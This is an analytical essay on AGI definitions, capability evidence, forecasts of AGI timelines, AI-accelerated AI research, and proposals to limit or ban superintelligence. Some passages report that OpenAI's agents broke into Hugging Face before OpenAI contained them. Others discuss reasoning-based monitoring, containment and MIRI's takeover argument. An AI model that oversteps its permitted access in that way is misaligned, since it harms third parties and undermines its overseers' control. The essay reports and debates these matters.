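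Much of this dispute is about whether AGI means a kind of mind or a kind of worker. Someone with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and nobody would deny that person general intelligence, but hardly anyone would hire them to run a project for a year. Agüera y Arcas and the Nature authors have a good case that present systems are AGI in the first sense. OpenAI's Charter uses the second, and by that standard the systems' missing memory and uneven judgement rule them out for now. OpenAI's own success rates are the best evidence against its hint that AGI may be here.

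### From one expert to an organisation

Genewein and colleagues, who measure superintelligence against large organisations of experts, treat even human-level AGI as not yet achieved and say it could take longer than a few years to reach. But they also list work by AI systems that would normally take a team. One system found and checked nearly a thousand flaws that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine running Linux, the operating system on most servers, and drafted fixes for them. Another translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

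Many copies of a model can divide up both jobs, with tests to catch the mistakes. These examples show that AI systems can already rival organisations at some kinds of work but fall short of one experienced employee at others.

| Ability | Compared with human experts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proving precisely stated theorems | Exceeds most, usually with expert guidance | The 2026 results in mathematics |
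| Finding flaws in software | Exceeds in speed and quantity | Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux (Genewein and colleagues) |
| Learning small unfamiliar games | Exceeds the median person tested; no experts exist | Fewer actions on 96% of levels (ARC Prize) |
| Producing a document from clear instructions | Matches or exceeds | GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons in GDPval |
| Programming tasks with automatic checks | Matches on many tasks, less reliably on long ones | A 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (METR) |
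| Day-to-day AI research | Falls short | Agents alone complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks (OpenAI) |
| Designing useful tests of AI | Falls short | METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America) |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Falls short | Models scored below people (Newsroom America) |
| Working out what a user wants | Falls short, at least in GPT-6.2 Astra | Users' reports (Mowshowitz) |
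| Completing whole freelance projects | Fell far short in 2025 | 2.5% accepted in the Remote Labor Index |
| Improving at a job through experience | Falls short | GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories |

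## When do developers and independent forecasters expect the target to be reached?

The leading developers currently expect AGI, or something close to it, between early 2027 and about 2029. The median expert on one large panel expects it around 2050. Some of the developers' earlier predicted dates have already passed, so outsiders can check part of their forecasting record.

### Forecasts that have come due

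AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five of them and marked four of those as missed, including one each from Musk, Altman and Amodei. The only correct one predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's Gemini achieved in 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than average, so one success in five is a poor guide to how often developers are right.

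| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI more capable than any individual person | April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents join the workforce | January 2025 | 2025 | Marked as missed, though many programmers were using agents by then |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet shown |
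| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: "very small discoveries" | November 2025 | 2026 | Exceeded in mathematics |

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. He had previously expected AGI by 2029, according to Sia.ru's *Маск*, but brought his date forward by several years. Amodei's forecast was too early, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has since come close to his figure for AI-written code.

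The research intern prediction is harder to grade. The Information reported Pachocki's prediction that OpenAI would have systems able to do research at an intern's level by September 2026. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No outsider judged the claim. OpenAI also disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but the definition sets no limit on how much help is allowed.

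OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) did not expect more significant discoveries until 2028. The proofs of 2026 reached that milestone about two years early, but only in mathematics.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Like Amodei, it used the term to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Three months later its co-founder Jack Clark was more guarded, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that such systems "could be buildable" by then (Clark, 2025). Claude's part in the Riemann proof fits the description for mathematics, but nobody has shown an AI system with comparable ability across most other disciplines, and only a few months remain before Anthropic's date passes.

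### OpenAI's automated researcher and other open dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but its description of that researcher has changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the original goal, from October 2025, as a fully autonomous research system. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki expected only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the research in tandem with OpenAI's staff. In September, the company described a researcher that works under human supervision. Fortune (2026) adds that it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

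Whether OpenAI meets its target could therefore depend on which version it uses. If AI systems did 30% of its research alongside its staff in March 2028, it would have met the June version but missed the original. OpenAI hasn't named a percentage, and it will again judge for itself whether it succeeded unless it agrees on a test with outsiders beforehand.

Hassabis has quickly brought forward his forecast for AGI. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*), which moved the near end of his range from 2030 to 2028. If he still requires AGI to have every cognitive capability of the brain, his forecast is bolder than the same forecast from someone who uses the median-human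 definition.

### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on this, but they measure different things. The share of research that Claude "leads" comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. gentic.news reports the comparison of research decisions, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity.

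| Developer | What it measured | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' running time for each day of human work | 3.1 eight-hour days, August 2026 | Whether the work was useful |
| Anthropic | Share of its code written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Time people spend reviewing the code |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision | 26%, August 2026; under 1% in February | An outside check, since Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
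| Anthropic | How often the best model's choice of next research step beat a person's | 64%, April 2026; 51% in November 2025 | Whether the whole project succeeded |
| Anthropic | Staff's productivity compared with working without AI, by their own estimate | About 12 times, October 2026 | The effect on the company as a whole |

The 3.1 workdays come to 24.8 hours, or about one agent running day and night for every researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of the agents' output.

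The twelvefold estimate is the most striking number and the least reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it comes partly from informal polls on Slack, an office messaging service, and that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Even if an estimate of this kind were accurate, the effect on the company would be smaller. If half of a project becomes 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has found that human review is now the bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly.

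### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

In its November assessment, METR tried to measure the effect on the whole company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and compared how fast the company's models had gained points on its version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

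The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that this drop may have occurred because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

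If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a pace of 1.9 times the old rate means that AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times, while a pace of 1.4 means about 1.3. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would be close to what he had expected.

There are also several reasons to doubt that the faster pace will last:

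- **Catching up:** Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the Epoch index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that its jump earlier in 2026 might simply have closed the gap.
- **Spending:** Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can fit with METR's finding, since training compute is only one of those inputs.
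- **New methods:** Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models. People can discover a method like that once and gain from it for a while without AI doing the research.
- **OpenAI's experience:** OpenAI also saw a steep improvement in 2026 and attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

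METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

### Forecasts from outside the companies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, responded to METR's assessment within days. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

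Larger groups expect human-level AI later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of its expert panel and a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The website Metaculus combines forecasts from its users. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

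| Forecaster | Date and sample | Event | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, six authors | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026, about 1,900 people | First general AI system | October 2032 |
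| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, expert panel | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023, AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
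| AI Impacts | October 2023, AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

A question's wording alone can change the forecast date by decades. The two AI Impacts questions are about nearly the same outcome, since an occupation consists of tasks, but their answers are 69 years apart. Metaculus's weaker question requires a system to pass a typed conversation test, answer school mathematics and reading questions, and learn an old Atari game. The stronger question adds a harder conversation test and a robot that can assemble a model car, and its forecast date is four years later.

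The Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI are conditional on its arrival before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050.

AI Futures expects AI that beats top experts at virtually everything about two decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. Definitions can't explain this gap, because AI Futures has the harder target. The main disagreement is probably about whether automated AI research will quickly produce the remaining abilities. AI Futures expects it to, and anyone who doubts this will give a much later date.

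Lifland and colleagues base their 2027 forecast on several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods use METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about itself, so they are not fully independent. The earliest date comes from the group's own simulation. They kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and the median of those runs reached a superhuman researcher in February 2027. But before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. Filtering the runs assumes that the 1.7 figure is right, although it may be too high, or the simulation may have been badly wrong.

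thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Anyone can make a simple forecast from METR's time horizons. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get from one to the other is:

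log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time as four months and Lifland's as four and a half. At Kokotajlo's rate, 3.4 doublings would take about 14 months, compared with about 24 at METR's original rate.

The other rows below use the 80% horizon of the same model and Naam's adjusted estimate for research tasks at OpenAI.

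| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, March 2026 | 5.4 | Around the end of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success on OpenAI's own tasks, October 2026 | 9.3 | November 2029 | March 2032 |

A model that reached 167 hours at 50% success would still fail at half of month-long tasks, and finding out that a month's work is wrong can take days. Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Measuring performance on OpenAI's ordinary research tasks pushes the date back by more than two and a half years, even if performance on them follows the same trend. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's results improved much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

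The starting point is uncertain too, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. If METR's suggested correction lowers the starting point from 16 hours to 11, the forecast date moves two to four months later.

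A month-long horizon wouldn't amount to AGI, since nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon would be enough to automate even programming, or whether any finite horizon would. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one because a new Claude model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

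### Are developers too early and experts too late?

Developers have reasons to announce early dates, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) raises the possibility that prominent forecasters exaggerate what AI can do to gain funding or relevance. The missed forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei were all too early, as this would predict. But sincere enthusiasts would make the same mistake, and OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too late.

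A developer can also gain by understating its progress. Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration of its research as a warning sign. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

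Outside evaluators have their own interests. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude for the work. It also depends on the company's goodwill for access, a weakness critics raise in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the evidence could show rivals how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause.

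Independent experts seem to have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast for when machines would beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Experts whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction are probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

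The boldest independent forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions in February and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, when they had more data. At 65%, the takeover of AI research would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

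AI systems have generally reached test scores sooner than the panels expected, but changes to ordinary work have come later than the developers expected. A forecast for AGI therefore depends on which kind of evidence the forecaster trusts more. Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have failed if, at the end of 2027, about a year from now, OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on human researchers to choose and direct most of their work and nobody has deliberately slowed down.

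## Should systems more capable than people be the target at all?

Some critics want AI developers to aim at something other than AGI, such as tools that make workers better at their jobs or systems that answer scientific questions but never act. Others want governments to forbid superintelligence until developers know how to control it. By the end of 2026, OpenAI itself had proposed a limit on how far AI should surpass people.

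### AGI as a guide for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make six objections to AGI as the goal that unifies the field:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use one word for different goals and don't notice that they disagree.
- **Bad science:** when a goal is vague, researchers can run experiments without saying what result would prove them wrong.
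- **False neutrality:** every definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities matter, but researchers often present theirs as purely technical. One of the examples is Legg and Hutter's universal measure.
- **Goal lottery:** money, luck and the available hardware can make a goal popular whether or not it is worthwhile.
- **Generality debt:** developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
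- **Exclusion:** a few companies with enormous computers choose the goals, with little input from users or from other disciplines.

Microsoft and OpenAI repeatedly changed the contractual meaning of AGI and then dropped it, which supports the charge of false consensus. But confusion about the term has harmed contracts and public debate more than engineering, because engineers work towards test scores and perplexity, which are precise. A test like the one Burnell and colleagues propose would remove much of the confusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would be enough, since the words "intelligence" and "general" lead people to expect too much however carefully someone defines them. They admit they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems.

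Generality debt is a deeper objection, and the results of 2026 provide evidence both for and against it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that nobody could tell in advance that skills in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear once models predicted text well enough. A research programme with only specific goals might have missed the mathematics. But OpenAI's agents also used their new skills to break into Hugging Face before OpenAI had worked out how to contain them. OpenAI had put off decisions about safeguards and then had to make them in a hurry.

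Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific goals and spread computing power more evenly among them. They point out that researchers neglected neural networks for years while industry funded rule-based "expert systems". But AGI was also an unfashionable goal in the early 2000s, so a field that supported many goals would have protected work on it too. Their argument is therefore stronger against concentrating on AGI than against anyone pursuing it.

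### AI that adds to human work

In his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues against making human imitation the goal of AI. He says AI that copies human abilities lets employers replace workers, who then lose bargaining power and, eventually, political power. If AI instead helps people do new things, they remain necessary and can still claim a share of the gains. He thinks engineers, executives and governments all favour replacement too much. Engineers see matching a person as a clear target, executives want to save on wages, and the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

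He also asks readers to imagine an inventor who automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had free pottery, free tunics and plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from things that nobody could make before.

AI that adds to human work could deliver much of the promised science. When Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, the mathematician chose the approach and Claude carried out much of the work. With this target, society would give up some of the savings from replacing paid labour, and investors would give up part of the return that justifies today's spending.

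A developer can't easily build AI that assists workers without also building AI that could replace them. A model that doubles a lawyer's output lets a firm take on twice as many cases or dismiss half its lawyers. The outcome depends on demand, taxes and managers, so Brynjolfsson wants changes in tax policy as well as in research. Human help may also stop being useful as AI improves. In the early 2000s, people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. If AI surpasses people at everything, lawyers too could add little or nothing to its work.

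### Systems that do not act on their own

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes that developers build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at predicting protein structures but is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would limit the computing power developers can use and make them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

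Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would keep intelligence and generality but remove autonomy. In 2025, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would propose theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world. It could also guard against harm from other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

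For medicine, the loss might be modest. In the ten-year drug programme described earlier, four years went on design work, which AI could speed up, and six on tests and trials. If an autonomous agent did the design work ten times as fast, the programme would take 6.4 years. A Scientist AI has to wait for people to ask the next question, so if it did the design work only twice as fast, the programme would take 8 years. The loss would be greater in mathematics. Claude got its August result on the zeta function by running a long search of its own, which a system that only answers questions would not do.

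Competing with companies that build agents would be harder. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with about $30 million in funding. Meta's capital budget for 2026 is nearly 5,000 times as large. Customers also pay for agents because agents finish jobs. Anyone with access to a capable question-answering model can turn it into an agent by writing software that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. The developer would therefore have to control how people use the model as well as its training.

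### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, though the limit could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

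Most arguments for restraint assume that an AI system might have the wrong aims. OpenAI gives a reason that would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, which is that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. For example, an aligned AI might design a new pension system that no economist can follow. The government could accept or reject the plan, but couldn't tell whether it sacrificed something voters care about. After enough such decisions, people would still be giving the orders, but they wouldn't understand what they had ordered. The danger is smaller where people can check a result without understanding it, as they can when a program like Lean verifies a mathematical proof, but no program can check a pension system that way.

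Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor models. Developers now monitor them partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking models for bad behaviour to work less well as models improve. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone, such as a method to replace this kind of monitoring.

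OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. By its own principle, the limit should be relative to people, but no point on the perplexity scale marks human ability. A perplexity limit could also miss large improvements. Mowshowitz noted that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might have allowed almost three years of progress.

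The largest gaps in OpenAI's proposal are practical. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the role of governments is also an open question. In a post reprinted by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

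Amodei made more definite proposals the same day. La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* reports that he wants binding law, including an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use an especially advanced new model to improve its successors.

The idea of a limit had been circulating since at least early October, when several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, suggested capping how intelligent future systems may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, observed that nobody yet has the means to enforce such a cap, that no single laboratory or country could impose it, and that the US government opposes it. OpenAI has not abandoned superintelligence. Altman and Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of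 the future.

### A prohibition and a halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would proceed safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supported the work. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates.

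The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called, goes further still. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the case in five steps:

1. Nothing will hold AI at the human level.
2. A superintelligence would very likely pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
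5. Governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough.

MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

| Proposal | What developers would have to stop | When they could continue | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going past each agreed threshold | When they show sufficient safeguards | Not specified; society would choose how far AI may surpass people |
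| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support | Scientists and the public |
| MIRI | Developing AI smarter than people | Not with anything like present methods | Governments |

OpenAI would let developers continue until they reach a threshold. The *Statement* would make them wait for broad consensus and strong support, but it does not define either. It also covers only systems that significantly outperform everyone at essentially all mental tasks, so a developer could build AGI and keep improving it. There is no practical test of general intelligence above the human level, so the developer might not know when the *Statement* began to apply to its system.

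MIRI's argument depends heavily on its third step, the claim that developers train a system to behave in certain ways but can't directly choose or read its goals. The Hugging Face break-in fits this worry, since OpenAI's agents did something the company had not intended. But OpenAI then contained them, and Amodei believes that developers can learn to build powerful AI safely. MIRI can answer that containment works only while the system is weaker than the people containing it. Experiments on weaker systems can't show what a superintelligence would do, so there is reason to doubt both MIRI's near-certainty and Amodei's optimism.

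MIRI's first step also raises a problem for thresholds. MIRI notes that in about a year, Go programs advanced from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If general systems improved as quickly, developers would need to agree on the limits and the inspectors well before the systems reached human level.

### What researchers and the public want

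In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist. Most developers would reject the choice in the first question, since they say they are doing both. The answers suggest that many researchers don't think AGI should be the priority but would not forbid pursuing it.

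The most detailed poll of the public on whether to build systems more capable than people is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The pollster described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all mental tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% wanted nobody ever to develop it, and another 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

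The institute published this poll three days before it released the *Statement*. The poll's introduction may have influenced the answers. It mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but respondents were also told that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

Three polls from September 2026 are more independent, although they covered pace and safety rather than the goal. They appear in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

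| Pollster | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI proceed? | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 US adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good; 13% bad |
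| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | The same | Which matters more for the US, safe development or staying ahead? | 73% safe development; 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US public, published 30 September 2026 | Does a possible AI threat to human survival concern you? | 73% concerned |

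CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 US adults in the same month, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. Opposition was stronger when people were asked about the goal itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October over half of US voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

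Many Americans still want what the developers promise. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build AI that performs as well as human experts. Only 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI. The second promise is much larger, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the most popular benefit doesn't depend on superintelligence. These polls covered only the United States, while OpenAI leaves the decision to "society" without saying which society it means.

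### What would giving up the target cost?

If superintelligence could cure diseases that people can't, every year of delay would mean more deaths. Nick Bostrom made this argument in a 2026 paper, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He concluded that, for people already alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Some rough numbers show how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8.2 billion. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than:

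30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reports. If the risk is 10%, a one-year delay would have to remove about one twenty-seventh of it to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay more than a third. If less capable AI could prevent three quarters of the deaths that more capable AI would, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall to a quarter of that, or about 0.09 percentage points. The argument from lost lives is therefore a strong objection to a long delay that achieves little, but a weak one to a short delay that researchers use well.

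Competition gives a company a reason not to abandon the goal on its own, but it doesn't justify rejecting a limit that also binds its rivals. Such a limit would need inspectors, who could find large data centres more easily than software. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty that relies on tracking AI chips. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If that requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 243 data centres to train today would need only one five years from now. Governments would have to keep lowering a limit on computing power or also restrict research into algorithms, which is much harder to police.

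It may also be impossible to keep the specialised benefits while giving up general systems. OpenAI describes most of its methods as ways of drawing out abilities that a model has already gained from general training. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can succeed where laboratories have spent decades collecting the right data. OpenAI's results in mathematics, by contrast, began when it upgraded to a model that was better at predicting text. A developer that wanted only the proofs would still have had to train a general model and accept its other abilities. The developer could then block dangerous requests, limit the model's tools and keep people in charge of each step, but these precautions would restrict how the model was used without making it less capable.
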